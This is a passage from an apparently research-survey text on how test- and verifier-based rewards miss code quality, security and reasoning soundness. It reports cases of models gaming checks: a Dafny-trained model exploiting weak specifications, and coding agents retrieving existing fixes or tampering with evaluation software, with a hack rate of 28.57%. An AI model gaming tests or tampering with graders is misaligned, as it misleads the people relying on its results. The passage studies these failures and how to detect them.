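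*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for a useful test of this kind: the reference program must return the expected output, and the wrong candidate must return something else. For the surviving mutant, the test that "1:05" should give 65 meets both requirements, but the test that "0:30" should give 30 meets only the first, because the mutant also returns 30.

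Differential testing assumes that the reference is correct. If the reference has a bug, the comparison rejects correct programs and accepts programs with the same bug. A reference can also be stricter than the task. Liang and colleagues describe a test that requires tied items in a sort to appear in one particular order. If the task never specified an order for ties, that test would reject a correct program that ordered them differently.

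Hidden tests are tests that play no part in the reward. After training on the three original tests, for example, a developer could check whether the function also returns 190 for "3:10" and 705 for "11:45". The drop in the pass rate when the hidden tests are added to the training tests estimates the gap. This works well for untested inputs, but hidden tests usually leave the same properties unchecked as the original ones.

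The best-known use of this idea is EvalPlus, a 2023 project that added many automatically generated tests to two standard sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. MBPP has an average of 3.1 tests per task, and EvalPlus added a set averaging 105.4. EvalPlus gets the expected answers by running each task's reference solution, so this is differential testing with saved results.

A more recent audit by Rajan (2026), which Zhang summarises, covered SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, two collections of tasks in which a model has to fix real software repositories. In between 25% and 28.5% of the audited tasks, the tests accepted at least one wrong solution. This range measures how many tasks have gaps in their tests, but not how often models submit wrong solutions that pass. Rajan also examined 134 public model submissions and found inflated pass rates on the tasks with exploitable tests.

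### Blind review with a human baseline

People have to judge properties such as readability. In a blind review, a researcher collects passing programs from the model and human-written programs for the same tasks, removes any sign of authorship, shuffles them, and asks experts to judge them by written criteria. The human programs provide a necessary baseline because experts also criticise their colleagues' code. If reviewers reject 40% of the model's passing programs and 30% of the human ones, much of the 40% reflects the reviewers' standards. To measure drift, the researcher would also include passing programs that the model wrote before training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has asked software maintainers to review passing code.

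Expert review is slow and expensive, and experts can miss subtle bugs. It also requires a clear definition of what counts as wrong. Zhang tried to check 24 programs blind and by hand, all of which had passed the original MBPP tests but failed the EvalPlus ones. Eight of the verdicts depended on peculiarities of the tests, and Zhang abandoned the check. In a second attempt, later evidence overturned six of 20 "wrong" labels.

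Language models could do some of this reading, but their reliability depends heavily on whose programs they read. Zhang asked GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge small models' programs without running them. Given a correct program and a wrong one that had passed the original tests, GPT-5.6 gave the correct one the better score about 96% of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89%. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and another large model, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judged their own programs, the figures were 62% and 64%.

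Swapping the two judges left the results between 59% and 64%, with no clear sign that the judges were more lenient toward their own work. The mistakes of stronger models may therefore be harder to spot regardless of who reviews them. This evidence is exploratory and comes from two models on short Python tasks, but it is a concern for anyone who plans to use one strong model to review another.

### Training on a leaky test suite

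Most audits examine tests or finished programs. Zhang's main experiment also examined what happens to a model trained on tests with coverage gaps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the prediction and the method of analysis before the data existed.

Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with GRPO on 250 MBPP tasks. In one arm, the reward came from the original tests, which Zhang calls leaky because they let some wrong programs through. In the other, it came from the EvalPlus tests alone, which Zhang calls hardened. Everything else was the same, including the tasks, the amount of training and the random seeds. Each arm had five runs of 400 steps, with groups of eight answers and no KL penalty. Zhang then used the EvalPlus tests to evaluate both arms on 292 tasks that neither had trained on.

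Before any training, Zhang also sampled 16 programs per task from the original model. Of the programs that passed the MBPP tests, 15.3% were false positives, meaning that they failed the EvalPlus tests. This check predicted well where wrong programs would later earn rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80 across tasks. On the tasks that the check had marked as leaky, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

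The leaky arm earned 8.37 percentage points more reward in training than the hardened arm. False positives made up 8.82% of all the programs it sampled and 15.0% of those that passed the original tests. Zhang's paper describes the 8.82% in one place as a share of rewarded programs and in another as a share of all programs, but only the second fits its other numbers. In the leaky arm, 49.97% of programs passed both sets of tests, and adding the 8.82% that passed only the original set gives a pass rate of 58.79%. This is exactly 8.37 points higher than the hardened arm's pass rate of 50.42%.

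Zhang checked all 2,821 of those programs against written rules and confirmed genuine errors in only 1,342 (47.57%). The margin of error is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster in particular tasks. In most of the other cases, the EvalPlus tests were at fault or the program was merely slow. In one task, the program must find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 added tests require wrong answers, such as 0 instead of 1 for "Aaa".

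About 7% of the programs that passed the original tests were confirmed to be wrong. This is probably an underestimate, since it leaves out wrong programs that passed both sets of tests. Counting every failure on the larger test suite as a wrong program would give 15%, more than twice as many. Zhang's estimate of the share of false positives that were genuine errors started at 68.84% and fell twice as the rules improved, which is a good reason to be careful with audits that count every failure on additional tests as a bug.

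On tasks outside training, the hardened arm scored 0.20 percentage points higher than the other arm, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Zhang had decided in advance to count a difference below 1.5 points as small, and the interval's upper limit was well below that. Both arms improved on the original model, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval. The experiment could not reliably detect differences between 0.2 and 1.5 points, so the leaky tests could still have lowered scores slightly.

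The 47 MBPP test tasks with known leaks provide weak evidence of such harm. The hardened arm led by 1.60 points on these tasks, but five of them accounted for 60% of that lead, and a second model family showed the opposite result.

### Selection or learning?

False positives could earn so much reward in two ways. The model might learn to write programs that exploit weak tests, or it might keep making its usual mistakes, some of which the tests miss. Zhang calls the second explanation selection and argues that it fits the results better.

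The most direct evidence that the model wasn't learning to exploit the tests is that false positives didn't become more common among rewarded programs. Their share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the margin of error. The share was also flat in a Llama model and fell slightly in a DeepSeek one.

Zhang also looked for the same mistakes in the three untrained models. For 11 tasks that kept producing false positives, Zhang sampled new programs from these models and selected those that passed the leaky tests but failed the others. On nine of the tasks (seven to ten, depending on how the three models are combined), the most typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' false positives. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model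 wasn't repeating one trick. A search for known signs of cheating found none.

GRPO helps explain this, because it gives all passing programs in a group the same advantage and so doesn't favour wrong ones over correct ones. But when every passing program in a group is wrong, GRPO favours only wrong programs over the failing ones. This happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, so training repeatedly rewarded wrong code, but the model showed no measurable sign of having learned from those rewards.

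The results match the ideal case of selection, where training makes passing outputs more common without changing the mix among them. The leaky tests created a coverage gap but no drift. Most of the extra reward was measurement error, and replacing the tests removed that error without making the model noticeably better at programming.

Because 400 steps may be too few to show growth, Zhang ran a preregistered follow-up of 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models, and again found none. The DeepSeek test was sensitive enough to detect a rise of about 0.43 percentage points per 100 steps. The Llama test was much less sensitive and would have missed a rise of four percentage points over the whole run about 63% of the time. All the models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the tasks were short. A larger model might discover shortcuts that these models couldn't.

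### Proofs cover every input but only the stated properties

Formal verification removes the problem of untested inputs. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes a specification of what must be true of the result. The verifier tries to prove that the program meets this specification for every permitted input. As with Lean, the proof covers only what the specification states.

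Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, use a search function as an example. It looks for a value x in an array and returns a position i. The specification has three conditions:

1. i is between 0 and the length of the array.
2. If i is less than the length, the item at position i is x.
3. No item before position i is x.

Together, these conditions force the function to return the first position of x, or the array's length if x isn't there. Without the third condition, a function that always returned the length would pass verification for every array, even though it would never find x. It would satisfy the first condition, and the second wouldn't apply.

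In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) saw a model exploit specifications like this. Tan trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 618 Dafny tasks converted from ordinary programming problems. A program earned 1 if it passed verification, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it did neither or had tampered with the specification. The average reward on separate tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

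Tan then read the model's answers to the five tasks that the training software had logged. One task, about packing cowbells, required only that the result be at least zero, and the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a helper function that calculated the answer, and the model called it. These five tasks show how the model got some of its reward, but not how often it did so across all 265 test tasks.

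Tan also defines a hack rate, the share of verified programs that changed the specification or switched off part of the proof. It has the same form as a coverage gap, but it would not count the cowbell program, which left the specification alone and was proved to satisfy it. Ma and colleagues' system has a similar limit. It compares each submitted specification with the original and penalises any change or unproved assumption, which defends well against tampering but doesn't help if the original specification was too weak.

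In response, Tan used a language model to rate the specifications and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks from a larger collection. In a new run on the kept tasks, the average reward on separate tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 and then dropped to 0.097. The new tasks were harder and used a different answer format, so the lower scores don't measure how much of the earlier progress came from weak specifications.

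Mutation testing can help find weak specifications before training. It plants a bug in a verified program and runs the verifier again. If the faulty program still passes, the specification may be incomplete. In *MutDafny*, Amaral and Mendes (2025) tested 794 Dafny programs this way, using 40 kinds of bug. They examined by hand some of the faulty programs that passed and found five specifications that needed strengthening, about one for every 241 lines of code they analysed.

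A mutation score for specifications is only a guide, and *DafnyCert* (2026) describes one such measure for Java specifications as a heuristic. Verifiers sometimes fail to prove true statements. A mutant may therefore fail verification because the verifier could not complete the proof, rather than because the specification ruled the bug out.

### Test rewards for coding agents

Coding agents work on whole repositories, where both the tests and the instructions can be wrong. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team describes turning changes to public software projects into training tasks. The tests for each task must fail on the old code and pass on the code with the real fix. This requirement ensures that the tests distinguish those two versions, but not that they match the instructions the agent receives. In some tasks, the instructions referred to private Slack discussions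 or the tests expected a spelling mistake from the original code.

The team treats reward hacking as a special case of a false positive. An ordinary false positive passes because the tests check too little, whereas in reward hacking the agent uses a shortcut, such as finding the original fix online or changing the tests. A fix found online may be correct, and hidden tests and differential testing would then both miss the problem, because the unscored property is how the agent obtained the program.

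To find bad tasks, the team built an automated judge that explores the repository, runs commands and compares the tests with the instructions. The best version, which was also given the real fix, identified 87% of the tasks whose tests human annotators had labelled as matching the instructions, but about 24% of its approvals on this point were wrong. Training on the filtered tasks still improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Tasks the model never solved were much more likely to be faulty, so some that seemed hard were probably broken.

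Qwen's agent passed 60.0% of its training attempts overall. It passed 72.3% of the attempts in which it retrieved an existing solution, but only 41.5% of those in which it tampered with the evaluation software, possibly because agents tamper mainly when they are stuck. Since many suspicious attempts fail, counting them doesn't give the number of passes that came from cheating.

With both the judge and a behaviour-monitoring system in place, the rate of tasks solved through hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three SWE-bench variants, while the rate of honest solutions rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If both rates are shares of all attempts, the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, and the coverage gap, measured as the share of passing solutions that were hacks, fell from about 42% to about 1%. Someone looking only at the test results would then have seen the agent get worse, even though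 it solved many more tasks honestly.

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as models become more capable, because training widens the gap between what a verifier checks and what people want. Zhang found no such widening, but tested much smaller models that wrote single functions and had little opportunity to look for shortcuts. Zhang also cites a study by Zhao and colleagues (2026) of agents on long tasks, where the gap was 28 percentage points larger for each tenfold increase in code size. That comparison is between tasks of different sizes, so it supports the concern about longer work but doesn't show that the gap grows during training.

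## What do tests miss about code quality, security and side effects?

Code that returns the right value for every valid input may still duplicate existing functions, give an attacker a way in or break a feature somewhere else. Researchers have looked for such problems by asking maintainers to review code that passes its tests, measuring its structure and trying to attack it.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

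In March 2026, METR published a blind review of patches (proposed code changes) for SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and 47 of the original human patches. They decided whether to merge each patch into the project or request changes, without being told where it came from.

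Of the AI patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and the other 31 had failed. METR checked the failed patches for good ones that the tests had wrongly rejected, and found such a patch for only one of 27 issues. In its main analysis, METR therefore assumes that maintainers would reject any patch that fails the tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. On average they still rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over final details on which maintainers disagree. To adjust for the reviewers' strictness, METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 50%.

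After this adjustment, the average test pass rate was 24.2 percentage points higher than the acceptance rate (standard error 2.7). The unadjusted difference was 34.9 points. Together, these two figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and about 23% satisfied a maintainer. Maintainers therefore accepted roughly 39% of the passing AI patches, compared with 68% of the human ones. If the desired property is a maintainer's approval, the coverage gap is about 61% for AI patches, but the same reviewers found a gap of 32% for human code.

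The standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 patches and could be off by about 13 points either way. The adjusted difference would be about 16 points with a human baseline of 55% and about 30 points with one of 81%, which is large in either case. The difference also appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18.3 points in scikit-learn to 43.1 in pytest.

The maintainers also gave a main reason for rejecting each patch. Some patches didn't solve the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

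METR also found weaker evidence that the gap was growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5. This difference is significant at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores.

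METR doesn't claim the models can't pass review. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a patch after comments. Better prompting might also fix many of the quality problems. The reviewers worked without continuous integration, the automated checks that normally run on a proposed change, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. Because the agents weren't told to write tests, METR asked reviewers to ignore missing ones, which favoured the models.

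An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, did treat missing tests as a problem. METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the human-written tests in 38% of attempts (±19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions for five kinds of problem and judged that none could be merged without further work.

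| Problem | Among 11 submissions that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four passing submissions. This review wasn't blind and had no human patches for comparison. The two projects also have very high standards, so the same code might be good enough elsewhere.

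In the table, problems other than those with core functionality were about as common in submissions that passed as in those that failed. Selection changes an unscored property only when passing and failing outputs differ in it. If this pattern held in a larger sample, making passes more common would by itself cause little drift in documentation or formatting, but four passing submissions are far too few to establish the pattern.

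### Code that agents keep extending

Both METR studies looked at single changes, but poor structure often causes trouble only later, when somebody has to build on it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes agents build on their own code. It divides 36 programming problems into 196 stages. At each stage after the first, the agent receives a new specification and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation.

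One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files, and later stages add other languages, pattern matching and automatic fixes. An agent that writes the first version around Python alone will have to rewrite much of it. The agent never sees the tests. The specifications describe only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the internal design.

Orlanski and colleagues measure two kinds of decline. Verbosity is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, roughly one plus the number of points where a function chooses between paths. Each function then gets a mass:

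mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the total mass of functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the total mass of all functions. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 3 and 9 lines each. The large function has a mass of 72 and the small ones have a mass of 9 each, so erosion is 72/108, or 67%.

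If the agent adds the next feature to the large function, the function grows to 49 lines with a complexity of 17, and erosion rises to 77%. If it instead writes a separate function of 9 lines with a complexity of 5, erosion falls to 59%. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since a function's whole mass starts to count once its complexity goes from 10 to 11.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the sequences and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of 10 or more grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded its main function from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It gave each of seven command-line options its own nearly identical pair of branches instead of writing one shared helper function.

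Most of this code didn't pass all its tests. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test in 14.8% of stages, and no model completed a whole problem. Because the measurements include failing code, they describe how agents write code in general and don't show how much the tests miss in programs that pass.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python projects. The human projects averaged 0.19 for verbosity and 0.34 for erosion, while the agents' code averaged 0.44 and 0.68. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects. The comparison warrants caution because no person attempted the same 36 problems. The researchers also based some of the 137 patterns on verbose code they had seen agents write, so the measure is more likely to flag agents' code than people's. The rise in verbosity is more convincing because it came almost entirely from duplicated code, which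 doesn't depend on those patterns.

When the prompt listed kinds of bloated code to avoid, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. Its erosion was then below the human average and its verbosity only slightly above. Much of the poor structure was therefore default behavior that the model could avoid when asked. Quality still usually declined from stage to stage.

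The prompt may also have made GPT-5.5's code less correct. The share of stages in which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, a difference of 11 stages. This would fit the idea that effort put into structure leaves less for correctness. But GPT-5.3 Codex cut its erosion from 0.64 to 0.42 with the same prompt and passed exactly as many stages as before, so improving structure doesn't always reduce correctness.

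### Working code with security holes

A functional test usually sends a program the inputs an ordinary user would. An attacker looks for inputs that nobody expected, so a program can pass all its functional tests and still be easy to break into. Several benchmarks now run both functional and security tests on the same code. *SecureVibeBench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example, BaxBench (2025), in which a model receives a description of a web service's interface and writes the entire backend from scratch. Newer benchmarks ask agents to work inside large existing projects.

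In *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 tasks based on past security fixes in open-source Python projects. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an AI agent and accepting the result with little review. For each task, they went back to the version just before the fix, removed the vulnerable feature and wrote a request for it that didn't mention security. One set of tests checks that the new feature works, and another, which came with the original fix, checks for the vulnerability.

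In one task, the agent had to write the password check for Django, a web framework. Its version returned immediately when an account had no usable password. It gave the correct result, but an attacker could measure the response time to work out which usernames exist. A secure version still runs a password check in that case, so that every reply takes about the same time.

SecureVibeBench has 105 tasks in C and C++, all based on memory errors. Chen and colleagues found the point where a developer first introduced each error and gave the agent the same task that developer had. They then tested the agent's code with a program that triggers the original error, and scanned it for new weaknesses with a static analyser, which looks for suspicious patterns without running the code.

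The newest of these benchmarks is LSCBench (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *Last Secure Code Benchmark*), which turns 150 real vulnerabilities into 450 tasks in seven programming languages. For each vulnerability, an agent has to fill in missing functions, write whole files and rebuild a larger part of the project. The table gives one strong result from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Agent | Code works | Works and is secure | Working code that is insecure |
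|---|---|---|---|---|
| SusVibes | SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
| SecureVibeBench | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.7% | 23.8% | 49% |
| LSCBench | Codex with GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 72% |

The last column measures a coverage gap, which is large in all three benchmarks. But it doesn't estimate how often AI-written code is insecure in ordinary use. SusVibes and SecureVibeBench contain only tasks that a human developer originally got wrong, so the human success rate is zero by design. LSCBench also draws on real vulnerabilities and favours the hardest ones. The benchmarks show that functional tests miss serious flaws, but not whether agents write less secure code than people.

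SecureVibeBench doesn't count a solution as secure if the static analyser raises a new warning about it. When Chen and colleagues checked 120 of these warnings by hand, 11.4% were definite vulnerabilities, 39.0% were risky under certain conditions and 49.6% were false alarms. The 49% in the table may therefore be somewhat too high.

Agents avoided some kinds of vulnerability much more often than others. The six models that Wu and colleagues tested wrote working, secure code in 34.3% of attempts at memory-safety tasks, but in 0.7% of attempts at tasks where the danger was revealing private information. Careful programmers check that an index stays inside an array in any project, but deciding which data a reply should leave out requires a policy, and the specification didn't state one.

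Wu and colleagues suggest that agents produce secure code mainly as a by-product of writing it well, possibly because developers train them to pass tests. This would fit the earlier account, in which training favours unscored habits that help a program pass. But the study didn't compare models trained in different ways. Human programmers also forget unstated security policies, so the models may have learned the same omissions from human code.

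More functional testing by the agent doesn't necessarily make its code more secure either. In one LSCBench task, Kimi-K3 rebuilt a service that imports uploaded archives. It wrote 33 checks, found and fixed a bug with corrupt files, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it failed all four security tests because it had used the default parser, which creates any type of object that an uploaded file specifies. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the parser's safe mode.

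Asking for the unscored property helped, as it did with code structure. Wu and colleagues added one sentence to every LSCBench task, asking the agent to make its code secure. The share of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked, whether or not they were secure, fell by only 1.5 points. Two other models improved by about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro barely changed. None of the four models given this reminder produced secure code for more than half of the tasks, and they still did very badly on tasks about private information.

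More specific advice helped less on SusVibes, where Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of security weakness to avoid in each task. The share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. The original instructions already included a general reminder about security, which may explain part of the smaller gain.

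### Can repairs and test feedback make code less secure?

In the benchmarks above, agents often repeated a person's earlier mistake, but they can also add new ones. Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, ran seven agent systems, all using GPT-4o-mini (a small model from 2024), on 150 security tasks. They collected 1,030 usable attempts and confirmed 170 cases where the code passed the available functional checks but was insecure.

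In 82 of these cases, the agent left out a defence that the task called for. In another 36, it added one that an attacker could get around. In the remaining 52, the repair introduced a new vulnerability. Ten of those repairs wrote a password, key or similar secret directly into the code.

The 52 cases are 31% of the confirmed failures and 5% of all usable attempts. Neither figure is a typical rate, because Bai and colleagues chose some tasks to find more examples of certain failures. Systems that divide the work among several AI roles, such as planner, programmer and reviewer, accounted for 41 of the 52. Two of these systems also produced configuration files, build scripts and test code, and some of the new vulnerabilities were in those files.

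Seeing test results while working could also affect security, because an agent may concentrate on making the tests pass. In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to write four kinds of network software. In one setting, the agent had a single attempt and couldn't run its code. In another, it had a small set of functional tests, a way to run them and up to three rounds of repair if its program failed.

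MiniMax-2.5 wrote a less secure HTTP forwarder, a program that passes web requests on to another server, when it had tests to pass. Attacks on the forwarder succeeded 25% of the time without tests and 42% with them. Li and colleagues suggest that the agent introduced weaknesses while changing its code to pass the tests.

This is very weak evidence. Each setting had four attacks on each of three programs, and 3 of the 12 attacks succeeded in the first setting and 5 of 12 in the second. A difference this small could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.67). The study also reports that every program written with tests passed the first official check, so none went through a formal repair round. The agent could still have run the tests and changed its code before submitting it, but the study doesn't test whether that caused the weakness.

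The same study found a much larger difference on a task that involved reassembling fragmented network packets. With tests available, Kimi-2.6 wrote three programs that passed the full test suite, but 22 of the 25 attacks with a clear outcome succeeded against them. Without tests, no model's programs had an attack success rate above 9% on this task. The three programs joined the fragments in order and never checked whether they overlapped, although the instructions listed this check. When the agent received a full security specification as well as the tests, only 2 of 27 attacks succeeded.

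Three programs from one model are too few to establish a general effect. When tests were available, the median attack success rate across all models fell from 2% to 0% on this task and stayed at 0% for the HTTP forwarder. Test feedback during a task also doesn't change the model's parameters, so even a reliable increase wouldn't be drift from training.

Li and colleagues found stronger evidence that models leave out defences they know about. They asked each model which security checks are needed in a DNS resolver, a program that looks up the address behind a website's name. One known defence randomly mixes capital and small letters in each query and rejects any reply that doesn't copy them exactly. Of the 14 models that wrote resolvers, 13 mentioned this defence at least once, but none of the 42 programs included it. After the researchers added a paragraph requiring it, the success rate of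 the attack it guards against fell from 100% to 34%.

### Side effects

A side effect is a change that goes beyond what the user asked for, such as breaking another feature or leaving temporary files behind. METR's maintainers rejected some passing patches because they broke unrelated code. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual checks and judged this by reading the patches, so they may have missed some breakages and suspected others that weren't real.

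SlopCodeBench measures some of this breakage by rerunning the tests from earlier stages. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests in 28.1% of stages, but passed all the new and old ones in only 14.8%. The difference can include old errors as well as new damage, because an error from an earlier stage can keep failing its test until the agent fixes it. Rerunning old tests is still an easy way to make the score reflect one kind of side effect, but it doesn't help with features that have no tests.

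Leftover files are harder to study because researchers often remove them. Before the maintainers saw the AI patches, METR deleted debugging files that the agents had left behind, since nobody had told the agents to remove them. For the first few patches, METR instead left the files in and told the reviewers to ignore them. This was fair to the models, but the acceptance rates therefore don't reflect these files.

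Test environments can also hide side effects. In LSCBench, once the agent finishes, the grading system copies only the files the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh container and runs the tests there. Anything else the agent deleted or changed would not affect the result. A clean container makes grading reliable, but developers who reuse this setup for training would reward programs without checking whether the agent caused damage elsewhere.

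Training may affect these habits. Mehta and Chen's coding adapter, described earlier, wrote more test and scratch files after training. This gave it more chances to leave files behind, but their count doesn't show whether it did.

### Do newer models write better code?

The evidence is mixed on whether newer models write worse code as their test scores improve, which might be expected if training on tests steadily damaged code quality. METR found that the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 mostly turned patches that failed the tests into patches that passed but had poor quality. A maintainer would reject both kinds, so test scores rose much more than acceptance rates, even though the patches had probably improved. METR found that the next step, from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, mostly improved code quality.

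SlopCodeBench includes several successive releases from two developers. Its erosion and verbosity figures are averages over all the stages each model attempted.

| Model | Stages passing every test | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
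| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |

OpenAI's models improved on both measures, while Anthropic's became slightly worse. Anthropic's declines are small compared with the variation between stages (a standard deviation of roughly 0.2), so they may not mean much. OpenAI's improvement is much larger, and it contrasts with METR's finding that GPT-5, an earlier model, wrote poorer code than competing Anthropic models, although METR relied on maintainers' judgement rather than a formula.

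Security may have declined in Google's models even as they solved more tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro solved 37.1% of SusVibes tasks with SWE-agent, compared with 18.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all four models in the study had solved, 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, averaged over three agent systems.

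Comparing the two models on the same tasks is the right method, but it leaves a small sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 of the 186 tasks with any one system, so the set that all four models solved can't be larger than that. With SWE-agent alone, the newer model's solutions were more often secure.

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of RLVR. Two releases may differ in their pretraining data, size, preference tuning and the software that runs them as agents. A developer may also have started to reward readable or secure code directly. The improvement of OpenAI's models on SlopCodeBench could therefore have happened without any reward for code quality, or because OpenAI began to reward it.

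A direct test would be a blind review of passing programs from several checkpoints of one RLVR run. The before-and-after experiments described earlier come closest. Zhang measured how often passing programs were wrong, while Mehta and Chen measured working habits and broken rules. We can't tell from their results whether RLVR makes passing code harder to maintain or easier to attack.

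## Does a correct answer or a checked proof mean sound and readable mathematics?

An answer matcher does not score whether the reasoning is sound, and a proof checker does not score readability. A proof checker therefore accepts a valid proof whether it is short and clear or sprawls over several thousand lines.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, then read its solutions. One problem asks for every pair of functions f and g on the positive integers that satisfies a certain equation. The model tried f(n) = n with g(n) = n, then f(n) = n + 1, and reached a contradiction each time. It then wrote down f(n) = n with g(n) = 1 without deriving it, checked the case n = 1, and declared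 this the only solution. It also claimed that applying f twice gives n², when it gives n. The final pair is correct, so an answer matcher would accept the solution.

Mang and colleagues had four annotators examine flawed solutions with correct answers from four benchmarks. They found six types of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, when the solution happens to be x = 2 | 34 |
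| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralization | Sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it always is | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes x = 1003 after several confused lines, with no derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, and the triangle with the largest area happens to be | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Gets x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

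The most common flaw, found in 26% of the 131 cases, is one of the easiest to repair, since a single line can rule out division by zero. A miracle step is more serious because it leaves out the solution itself.

Flawed solutions matter most when the model has many attempts at a hard problem. With 1,024 attempts at each of the AIME 2024 competition problems, the model found the correct answer at least once on 57.9% of them, but Gemini-2.5-Pro, serving as judge, found a sound solution on only 26.7%. More than half of the problems the model appeared to solve therefore had no sound solution in any attempt.

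Mang and colleagues suspected that the model could already give some of the correct answers without reasoning, so they made it answer that way and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was on the list for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the correct one about 6% of the time.

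For problems with miracle steps, the correct answer was on the list 83% of the time, compared with 63% for the other types. This fits the idea that the model remembers an answer from its pretraining data and jumps to it when a derivation fails. But if the comparison uses only the 21 miracle steps in the table, the 20-point difference could be due to chance. Mang and colleagues also say they haven't shown that memorization causes miracle steps.

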